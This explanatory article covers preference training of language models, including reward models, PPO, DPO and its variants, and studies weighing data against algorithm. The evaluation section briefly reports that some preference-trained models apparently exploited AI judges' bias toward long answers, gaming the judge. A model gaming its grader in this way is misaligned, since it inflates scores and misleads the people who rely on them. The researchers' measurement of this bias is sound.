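# Preference data or preference-optimisation algorithm: which matters more in training language models

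## How a language model is trained on preferences

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and adjust the model so that it writes more answers like the better one. Before this stage, they train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues text but has not been trained to answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with scraps of web text about governors, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Post-training is the work of turning a base model into an assistant, and it includes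 preference training.

A team with a fixed budget for this stage can buy more pairs, buy better ones, or work on the algorithm that learns from them. Practitioners disagree about which improves the model most, and the debate is hard to follow without knowing how the algorithms use a pair.

### One prompt with two answers

One prompt in Lambert's book reads, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." One answer bluntly tells the user to run through the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run, asks the user to choose the one or two points that matter most, and recommends rest.

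In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), somebody writes one good answer to a prompt, and the developer trains the model to reproduce it token by token. As Lambert explains, this teaches the model to respond reliably in question-and-answer form, but it contains no example of what to avoid. A preference pair includes such an example. An annotator reads both answers above and picks the warmer one, and the developer stores the prompt with that answer marked chosen and the other rejected. The annotator may be a person or an AI judge, a language model that compares answers in a person's place.

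Most later work starts from InstructGPT, the procedure OpenAI developed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set of some 13,000 prompts and then ranked model answers to 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, so a single prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Two contractors judging the same comparison agreed about 73% of the time. Over a quarter of the judgements could therefore have gone the other way with a different annotator, and this noise affects every algorithm that trains on the pairs.

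From the pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They built it from the SFT model by replacing the last layer. Nobody tells a reward model what number an answer deserves. It learns from comparisons alone, through a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model:

\[
P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
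\]

Here \(r_A\) and \(r_B\) are the rewards of the two answers, and \(\sigma\) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If the warm answer has a reward of 2 and the blunt one a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 of a hundred annotators should pick the warm answer. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose the warm answer, the loss is 0.31. It would be 1.31 if the two rewards were swapped.

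The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, so the scores have no absolute meaning. DPO (below) depends on this fact.

The InstructGPT reward models predicted contractors' choices with 72% accuracy when they had trained on comparisons from those contractors, and 70% when they had not. The contractors disagreed with one another often enough to leave little room for higher accuracy.

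### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

The policy is the language model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The developer wants it to put more probability on answers with high rewards. Pushed without limit, though, the policy would move towards text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores are unreliable. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model, and to charge the policy for moving away from it:

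\[
\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)
\]

Here \(x\) is the prompt, \(y\) is an answer sampled from the policy \(\pi\), and \(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\) is the reference model. The second term, the KL penalty, is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own answers and multiplied by a coefficient \(\beta\). The average is zero when the two models are identical.

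A toy case shows what \(\beta\) does. Suppose that only our two answers exist, that the reference model writes each half the time, and that the rewards are again 2 and 1. With \(\beta\) at 1, the policy that maximises the objective writes the warm answer 73% of the time. With \(\beta\) at 10 it does so 52% of the time, almost the same as the reference model. With \(\beta\) at 0.1 it writes the blunt answer only about once in 22,000 times, which is fine only if the reward model is right about these answers.

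### PPO

Ouyang and colleagues pursued this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had developed it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

1. The current policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The training code subtracts the KL penalty, which InstructGPT applied at every token.
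3. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. The gap between the reward obtained and this estimate is the advantage: positive if the answer turned out better than expected, negative if worse.
4. An update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, within limits. PPO follows the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy wrote it. With the usual limit of 0.2, a good token earns no further credit once the ratio passes 1.2, and a bad one none once the ratio falls below 0.8.
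5. After a few passes over the batch the code discards it, and the updated policy writes a fresh one.

"Proximal" refers to the limit in step 4, which makes a large difference to performance. Schulman and colleagues tested the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, with and without the limit. The average score was 0.82 with the limit set to 0.2 and -0.39 with no limit, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

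PPO takes a lot of computing resources for language models, because the developer has to run the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function together, and the policy has to generate text throughout training. Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, which was trained with PPO, to those of its base model, GPT-3, 85% of the time, and to those of an SFT model of the same size 73% of the time. The second figure measures what preference training adds to SFT. It doesn't separate the effect of the comparisons from that of PPO, because the SFT model was trained with neither.

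### DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the same pairs without a separate reward model and without generating any text during training. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

\[
\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)
\]

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by the total \(Z(x)\) so that the probabilities sum to one. The percentages in the toy case come from this formula. \(Z(x)\) is easy to compute when there are two possible answers, but with real text it is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which nobody can compute.

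Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved the equation for the reward instead:

\[
r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)
\]

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the subtraction the term cancels. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference model. Putting the policy in training, \(\pi_\theta\), in the place of \(\pi^{*}\) and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer \(y_w\) and a rejected answer \(y_l\):

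\[
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)
\]

Suppose that after some training the log-ratio for the warm answer is +2, so the policy gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. For the blunt answer the log-ratio is -3, so the policy gives it about a twentieth of the reference model's probability. With \(\beta\) at 0.1, the margin is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. At the start of training, the policy and reference model were identical, so both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update has a larger weight the more wrongly the policy orders the pair. In this example,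 the weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 when the margin reaches 0.5.

Log-ratios of -1 and -6 would also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, although the policy would be less likely to write the warm answer than before training. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert points out that in real runs the margin can widen while the probability of the chosen answer drifts down. Researchers have proposed many modified losses, some of them to fix problems like this, and Lambert calls the whole family, including DPO, direct alignment algorithms.

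DPO's derivation starts from PPO's objective, and in theory the two methods have the same optimum if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and there are enough pairs to determine the rewards. In practice, DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset, whereas PPO keeps generating new ones and having them scored. In their own tests, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO as good as PPO or better at summarising and single-turn dialogue, though by later standards the tasks were narrow and the models, at up to 6 billion parameters, were small.

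### On-policy data and rounds

Answers written by the current version of the model in training are on-policy data. Answers from anything else, including a person, another model or a much earlier version, are off-policy. PPO is on-policy by design, and it is called an online method because the model writes the answers during training. DPO usually runs offline, on pairs of answers collected beforehand. If the SFT model wrote both answers in each pair, the data is on-policy at the first update and becomes less so with each later one. Pairs from a public dataset are off-policy from the start. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggested first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers, to bring it closer to the model or people that wrote them.

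Developers can also refresh the data between training runs. In each round, they collect or generate data, train on it, and use the new model to produce data for the next round. Ouyang and colleagues described repeating these rounds in 2022, but most of their comparisons came from SFT models. The practice has since become common, and the current online edition of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes leading models by 2026 as going through many rounds.

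### How researchers score the result

Comparisons between training methods lean on a small number of tests, and three of them recur. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school-level mathematics problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, published at OpenAI. One of the problems, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), concerns a girl who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. The standard solutions take between two and eight calculations. A program compares the final number, here 72, with the stored answer, so no opinion enters the score. (Developers can use the same sort of check as a training signal, which they call a verifiable reward.)

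AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use an AI judge to measure the quality of open-ended answers, which can't be checked against a stored answer. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, writes a baseline answer to each and also judges the comparisons, and the score is the tested model's win rate. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected Arena-Hard's prompts from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate the prompts for qualities such as specificity and required expertise, and kept 500 hard ones. For each prompt, the judge works out its own solution, then marks its preference between the tested model's answer and an older GPT-4 model's answer on a five-point scale. It then repeats the comparison with the answers in swapped positions.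 A full evaluation costs about 20 dollars.

Li and colleagues designed Arena-Hard to tell similar models apart. On 20 leading models of the time, it gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for 87% of model pairs, compared with 83% for AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for length and 23% for MT-Bench, an older test of the same kind. Both newer tests ranked the models in nearly the same order as human voters did, with rank correlations of 0.93 for Arena-Hard and 0.92 for AlpacaEval 2.

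The correction for length is needed because AI judges tend to reward long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing only an instruction to the tested model. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for length, they used a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the identity of the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. This narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to 41.9–51.6% and, on a broader set of models, raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

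Ten points is still a large change from a single line of prompt. A five-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 is not clear evidence of improvement if the new training method also makes answers longer, and readers can conclude little from a paper that reports only the uncorrected win rate. The models that lost the most places under the correction were open models that had been through preference training. Dubois and colleagues interpret this as consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

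*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) named three biases in AI judges: position bias (most of the judges favoured whichever answer came first), verbosity bias (a preference for longer answers), and self-enhancement bias (a judge's possible preference for its own answers, which the study had too little data to confirm). Newer judges have some of the same faults. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges were more consistent when they reasoned before giving a verdict (91–94%, against 83–91% without reasoning), but these figures exclude verbosity, which remained a problem. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and self-preference varied from model to model. The size and even the direction of the error therefore depend on the judge. If the same AI judge labels the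 training pairs and grades the test, a high score may mean only that the policy has learned that judge's habits.

### The dispute

In 2024 Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, used his newsletter Interconnects to survey the training recipes that Meta, Nvidia and Apple had just published. He advised readers not to fixate on the algorithms. He thought the teams had mostly chosen them for engineering simplicity, and that small changes to the loss function brought marginal gains. He called data quality "king" and said filtering the data was the most important part of training. But he saw no reason to dispute the view that DPO is easier to scale while online reinforcement learning such as PPO has a higher performance ceiling.

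The survey also reports that Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3 at Meta, would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences. In the original interview, on the podcast Latent Space, he was asked how he weighed preference annotation against demonstrations for SFT, and he answered "100% to RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general name for training on human preferences). He was comparing two kinds of data, so his answer doesn't favour data over algorithms, as people sometimes assume, or help in choosing between PPO and DPO. He preferred RLHF because people judge better than they write. A few weeks into the Llama 2 project, the model's answers were already mostly better than the annotators' own, so it had little left to learn from demonstrations, but an annotator who can't write a good haiku can still tell which of two is better. Asked how much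 preference data was enough, he said only that the gains were not levelling off yet.

Lambert has since stated both parts of his position more strongly. He says in his lecture that the algorithm matters "far less than the base model and the data", but also that DPO can produce a solid model, though not the best one. These statements are compatible if data accounts for most of the difference between teams' models, and the algorithm for a smaller difference that appears once the data is good. We can't tell from published recipes whether this is true, because each laboratory changed its data, algorithm and base model together.

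## Changing the data and the algorithm on the same model

Separating the effect of the data from that of the algorithm requires keeping the starting model fixed and changing one thing at a time. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, did this and is the main source for the claim that data matters more. Lambert co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for the view in his newsletter. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, he says he had heard in off-the-record conversations that PPO can beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average", and the team wanted to know whether they could get PPO to work that well themselves.

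Every run in the main experiments started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute had built from Meta's Llama 2. The team tested the trained models on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factuality (the MMLU exam questions), reasoning (GSM8K and Big-Bench Hard), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), coding (two sets of programming problems), safety (two benchmarks), and instruction following (IFEval and both versions of AlpacaEval). The safety benchmarks test whether a model writes toxic text, and whether it refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones that look similar. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check. The overall score is the average of the six category scores, so TruthfulQA alone counts as much as the three instruction-following benchmarks together.

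### One algorithm, fourteen sets of pairs

Ivison and colleagues first ran DPO on 14 sets of preference pairs. Human annotators labelled some of these sets, others came from votes on web forums, and language models generated the rest. UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers, appears twice. One version uses GPT-4's overall score to determine the chosen and rejected answers, and the other uses the average of its scores for separate aspects of each answer.

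They also ran PPO on five of the sets. To reduce computation, they cut the larger sets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, and reran DPO on the smaller versions so that both algorithms used the same labels.

| Preference data | Source | Pairs | DPO, all pairs | DPO, at most 60,908 | PPO, same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, scored by aspect | synthetic | 60,908 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
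| UltraFeedback, overall score | synthetic | 60,908 | 60.3 | | |
| Nectar | synthetic | 180,099 | 59.2 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | human | 158,530 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| HelpSteer | human | 9,270 | 58.0 | | |
| StackExchange | web | 500,000 | 57.8 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Capybara | synthetic | 7,563 | 57.2 | | |
| Orca Pairs | synthetic | 12,859 | 57.2 | | |
| SHP-2 | web | 500,000 | 56.9 | | |
| PRM800k | human | 6,949 | 56.9 | | |
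| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | synthetic | 19,465 | 56.9 | | |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | human | 9,686 | 56.2 | | |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | human | 20,465 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | human | 34,269 | 51.5 | | |

The SFT model scored 56.8. DPO raised that score by 4.2 points when trained on the better version of UltraFeedback, and lowered it by 5.3 when trained on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes. Most of the datasets made very little difference. The median score is 57.2, only 0.4 points above the SFT model.

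A single category explains much of the result at each end of the range. With UltraFeedback, the TruthfulQA score rose from 56.6 to 69.3, which accounts for 2.1 of the 4.2 points. With the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes, the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. If it had stayed at 91.8, the average would have been 57.2, the same as the median dataset. The team attributes the fall to a tendency among the site's volunteers to prefer more toxic answers. The range would therefore be much narrower for a developer who doesn't care about safety scores. It would also be narrower for one who avoids Chatbot Arena, since the other 12 datasets run from 56.2 to 61.0.

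All the models scored within a point of one another on factuality. Preference pairs of this kind seem to change how a model answers much more than they change its factual knowledge.

The number of pairs is a poor predictor of which dataset is better. HelpSteer did about as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the pairs, and two sets of half a million pairs from the web scored well below UltraFeedback. Within a dataset, extra pairs helped somewhat. Cutting StackExchange to about an eighth of its size lowered the score by 1.1 points, and smaller cuts to Nectar and HH-RLHF lowered it by 0.8 and 0.3 points.

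Ivison and colleagues concluded that how the annotator judges between two answers matters more than the quality of the answers. The two datasets with separate scores for each aspect, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, both did well for their size. UltraFeedback gives the cleaner test because its two versions use the same prompts and pool of answers. Choosing pairs by the averaged aspect scores gained 0.7 points. The team also built three subsets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with answers from weak, middling and strong models. DPO on these scored 57.5, 58.1 and 57.3 respectively, so using the strongest models' answers brought no benefit.

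### DPO and PPO on the same pairs

For the PPO runs, the team trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset's pairs and then trained the policy on prompts from the same dataset. PPO used no more labels than DPO, but it also trained on answers the policy wrote during training, and those answers may account for part of its lead.

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The average gain was 0.7 points, which was just significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test. Scores varied far more across datasets, by 6.3 points under both algorithms. The dataset accounts for about 96% of the variance among the ten averages, and the algorithm for less than 3%.

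The five datasets also rank in the same order under both algorithms. DPO on each dataset gave a better model than PPO on the dataset ranked just below it. For instance, DPO on Nectar (58.4) beat PPO on HH-RLHF (57.9). If datasets generally rank the same under both algorithms, a team can compare them using DPO, which takes less compute, and keep its choice when it moves to PPO.

PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average, but the difference varied by category. PPO was better by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and worse by 2.5 in truthfulness. Factuality and instruction following hardly changed. The coding gain is the most convincing because it appears on all five datasets. The safety gain comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO had sharply lowered safety. PPO scored 79.4 there and DPO 67.3, but PPO was slightly less safe on three of the other four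 datasets. Truthfulness fell on four datasets and rose on UltraFeedback. In reasoning, the team noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to work through a problem step by step, even when the prompt contained no example of this.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Ivison and colleagues report a score of 62.2 for the UltraFeedback PPO setup in their main results but 61.7 in an appendix on training speed, and they don't explain the discrepancy. That half-point difference is most of the average gap between the algorithms. PPO led on all five datasets, which is better evidence in its favour than the size of its lead on any one of them.

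They also tried both algorithms on a newer model, Llama 3 8B, with UltraFeedback only. The SFT model scored 61.3, DPO scored 64.1, and PPO, with a reward model the same size as the policy, scored 64.9. The accompanying text says that DPO did better, which looks like a slip, since PPO has the higher score. The 0.8 lead is close to what they had found on Llama 2, but Lambert wrote in Interconnects that early attempts to use PPO on other base models had not gone as well. He also described the PPO models as "extremely yappy" despite their high scores on the length-corrected AlpacaEval.

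### Larger reward models and extra prompts

With PPO, a developer can improve the reward model as well as the preference pairs, or add prompts without labelled answers. Ivison and colleagues tried both on Tülu 2.

They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback alone and on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs. To test the reward models directly, they drew 16 answers to each prompt from the SFT model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. On the benchmarks that call for longer answers, this raised the average by 5.8 points with the small UltraFeedback reward model and by 10.3 with the large one. The difference was much smaller after PPO training, when the policy scored 62.2 with the small reward model and 62.8 with the large one.

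The mixture did not help. Policies trained with the two mixture reward models scored 61.6 and 61.8, below the 62.2 from the small UltraFeedback model. But the small mixture model had easily the best result on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. It scored 79.8, compared with 61.0 for the small UltraFeedback model, so using RewardBench to choose between these two would have led to the worse policy.

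The results were different for mathematics. On GSM8K, the policy scored 53% with the small UltraFeedback reward model and 58% with the large one. When the team replaced the general prompts with prompts from GSM8K's training set, their best model reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. Changing the prompts helped only with the 70-billion-parameter reward models. The small UltraFeedback reward model did worse on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's, perhaps because it couldn't judge answers to questions unlike those it had been trained on.

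Adding maths and coding prompts lowered general performance. The team combined them with UltraFeedback's prompts and drew a random sample of the original size. The overall average then fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each of the four reward models. On Llama 3 8B, with the large reward model, it fell from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's average.

### What "matters more" can mean

Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Their results support this order for the overall average but not for GSM8K. On GSM8K, a larger reward model added 5 points and targeted prompts another 4, whereas they report that PPO beat DPO by at most 2.5 points in mathematics.

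The ranking also depends on which datasets and algorithms the study included, because it compares the gap between the worst and best datasets with the gap between DPO and PPO. In Lambert's summary in Interconnects, DPO on HH-RLHF adds 1.3 points to the SFT model, replacing HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback adds 2.9, and replacing DPO with PPO adds 1.2. For a team using HH-RLHF, better data therefore adds more than twice as much as the better algorithm. A team starting with Nectar would have gained 1.8 from the move to UltraFeedback, and one starting with the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes would have gained 9.5. A team already using UltraFeedback with overall scores could gain 0.7 from the better scoring, which is less than PPO then added.

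The two ranges also aren't directly comparable. The data range covers every sort of public dataset, including some that made the model worse. The algorithm range covers only two methods, which pursue the same objective and used settings the team had picked in pilot runs. Badly run PPO can be much worse than DPO. In the pilot runs, training for more than one pass over the prompts sometimes made the model collapse entirely, and a weak KL penalty with the small reward model led to large drops in the overall score. If failed settings were counted as failed datasets were, the algorithm would look much more important.

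For coding, the choice of dataset mattered much more under DPO than under PPO. DPO scores ranged from 39.0 with Nectar to 45.9 with UltraFeedback, while PPO scores stayed between 45.6 and 47.7 across all five datasets.

Training time also matters for a team with a fixed budget. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took nine hours with DPO. PPO took three days, plus about ten hours to train the reward model. A team could therefore try several public datasets with DPO in less time than a single PPO run takes. This comparison doesn't cover commissioning new human labels, and the paper gives no figures for their cost.

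The paper's abstract reports that good preference data brings improvements of up to 8% and that PPO beats DPO by up to 2.5%. These numbers aren't comparable, though people sometimes use them to argue that data matters more. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a theoretical survey, sets them side by side under the heading "Data Quality Dominates" and suggests that the field may be working on the wrong variable. The 8% is an improvement in instruction following and truthfulness over the SFT model, which had no preference training, so it includes whatever DPO would have gained from mediocre pairs. The 2.5% is the gap in mathematics between two preference-trained models.

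A fair comparison uses the same test and the same starting point. In instruction following, with equal numbers of pairs, switching from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback under DPO raised the score by 6.2 points, while switching from DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback raised it by 1.6. Changing the data also had the larger effect on the overall average, so the survey's conclusion may well be right for these datasets, even though its argument is wrong.

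The study does not show that DPO can match PPO when the preference data is good, though Raheja and Pochhi also cite it for that. PPO's joint-largest lead, 1.2 points, was on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets. DPO came closest on HH-RLHF, a middling dataset. Elsewhere in their survey, Raheja and Pochhi cite the same study for the finding that PPO does better when the data lacks diversity. That is also hard to reconcile with the UltraFeedback result, since Ivison and colleagues credit the dataset's success partly to its diverse prompts.

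### Newer models

The models in these experiments are now outdated. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the full design, with both DPO and PPO on several datasets. Newer studies that vary only the data or only the algorithm allow a partial check.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public datasets by running DPO on each with eight SFT models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and identical training settings. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst dataset was 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and it ranged from 1.9 to 5.2 across all eight models. TuluDPO came first on every model, but a curated mixture of all five datasets beat it by 2.1 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen. So the choice of data still makes a difference of several points on newer models. The gaps are smaller than the 9.5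 points on Tülu 2, but Chatbot Arena did badly there because of its safety scores, and these benchmarks included no safety tests.

In the single-author preprint *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models using different algorithms on the same training problems, taken from GSM8K. The 1.5-billion-parameter models' GSM8K scores ranged from 38.7% with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, to 58.0% with a form of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each sampled answer against the average of several. This 19.3-point spread is twice the range between datasets on Tülu 2. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the same models were within 0.47 points of one another. With 7 billion parameters, where Li ran only SFT and offline methods such as DPO, the spread was 9.4 points on GSM8K and 0.71 on the general benchmarks.

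The relevant figure for the algorithm's effect depends on whether the developer wants a model for school mathematics or for other tasks. Even the GSM8K spread partly reflects formatting. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% when the checker accepted answers in any layout, but 10.7% when it required the standard one.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared many more algorithms. According to Li, it tested 17 in 3,500 runs, all at one model size. The paper's title lists tasks, rewards and hyperparameters as the other things varied, but not preference datasets.

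*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on choosing which answers to label, comes closest to a newer experiment that varies both the data and the algorithm. It compares several ways of building preference pairs under DPO, SimPO and IPO, another DPO variant. Two methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, were among the best under all three algorithms, but the ranking of the others changed. Randomly chosen pairs and the original UltraFeedback pairs did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, though only in large numbers. The DeltaQwen dataset was good enough for DPO on common tasks but did less well with the other two algorithms. The dataset ranking that Ivison and colleagues found to be stable under DPO and PPO may therefore not hold for other pairs of algorithms.

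## How much the loss function changes the result

Researchers have proposed many losses as improvements on DPO, including IPO and SimPO. Li tested 20 such variants, and there are now enough to fill a survey. Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats DPO, but they use different models, data and settings, so readers can't compare the claims directly.

### What each loss changes

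With \(\rho_w\) and \(\rho_l\) standing for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, the DPO loss is

\[
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)\big)
\]

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) keeps the log-ratios and changes the shape of the penalty:

\[
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(\rho_w-\rho_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2
\]

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios widens, so training on a pair has no stopping point. IPO sets a target for the gap, which is 5 when \(\beta\) is 0.1. In the earlier example, the log-ratios were +2 for the warm answer and -3 for the blunt one. They differ by exactly 5, so IPO's loss is zero, while DPO's is 0.47. If the gap grew to 8, DPO's loss would drop to 0.37, but IPO's would rise to 9 and its next update would narrow the gap.

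Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model and corrects for length. Let \(\ell\) be the average log-probability per token that the policy gives an answer:

\[
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_w-\beta\,\ell_l-\gamma\big)
\]

Suppose the warm answer has 50 tokens with an average log-probability of -1, and the blunt one has 20 tokens with an average of -1.5. The blunt answer is far more probable as a whole (a total of -30 against -50), largely because it is shorter, but the warm answer leads by 0.5 per token. Because of the extra term \(\gamma\), the warm answer needs a lead of more than \(\gamma/\beta\) per token before the formula gives it better than even odds. With \(\beta\) at 2 and \(\gamma\) at 1, that threshold is 0.5, which equals the warm answer's lead. The expression in brackets is therefore 1 - 1 = 0 and the loss is 0.69, the same as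 for DPO at the start of training.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also does without a reference model. It turns the per-token probability \(p=e^{\ell}\) into odds, and adds an SFT loss on the chosen answer:

\[
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\ell_w-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big)
\]

For the same two answers, \(p\) is 0.37 and 0.22, the odds are 0.58 and 0.29, and the preference part of the loss is 0.40. Because the loss includes the SFT loss, a developer can train a base model in one stage instead of two.

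Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which borrows from behavioural economics, changes the labels from comparisons between answers to a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer, so the developer doesn't need two answers to the same prompt.

| Loss | Shape of the penalty | Corrects for length | Reference model | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | logistic, no stopping point | no | yes | pairs |
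| IPO | squared distance from a target gap | no | yes | pairs |
| SimPO | logistic, with a minimum lead | yes | no | pairs |
| ORPO | logistic on odds, plus SFT | yes | no | pairs |
| KTO | separate terms for good and bad answers | no | yes | single answers |

### Pairwise and pointwise objectives

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, argue that the most important difference between losses is one that developers rarely discuss. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. DPO, IPO, SimPO and the preference part of ORPO are all pairwise. A pointwise loss has one term that raises the chosen answer's score and another that lowers the rejected answer's, whatever the gap between them. If \(s\) is the score, the simplest versions are

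\[
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}}=-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{point}}=-\log\sigma(s_w)-\log\sigma(-s_l)
\]

Suppose the chosen answer to some prompt scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. The order is right, and the pairwise loss is only 0.13. The pointwise loss is 1.36, nearly all of it from the rejected answer, because its score is above zero. Subtracting 2 from both scores leaves the order, the gap and the pairwise loss unchanged, but lowers the pointwise loss to 0.63. Pointwise training therefore rewards a change that doesn't affect the ranking.

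This affects how much weight each pair gets in the update. Suppose the answers to a second prompt are scored in the wrong order, with -0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one. The pairwise loss gives this pair a weight of 0.73 and the first pair, with its scores of 3 and 1, only 0.12. The pointwise loss lowers the score of the first pair's rejected answer with a weight of 0.73, which is more than the 0.62 it applies to each answer in the second pair, even though only the second pair is in the wrong order.

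### Eight losses under one protocol

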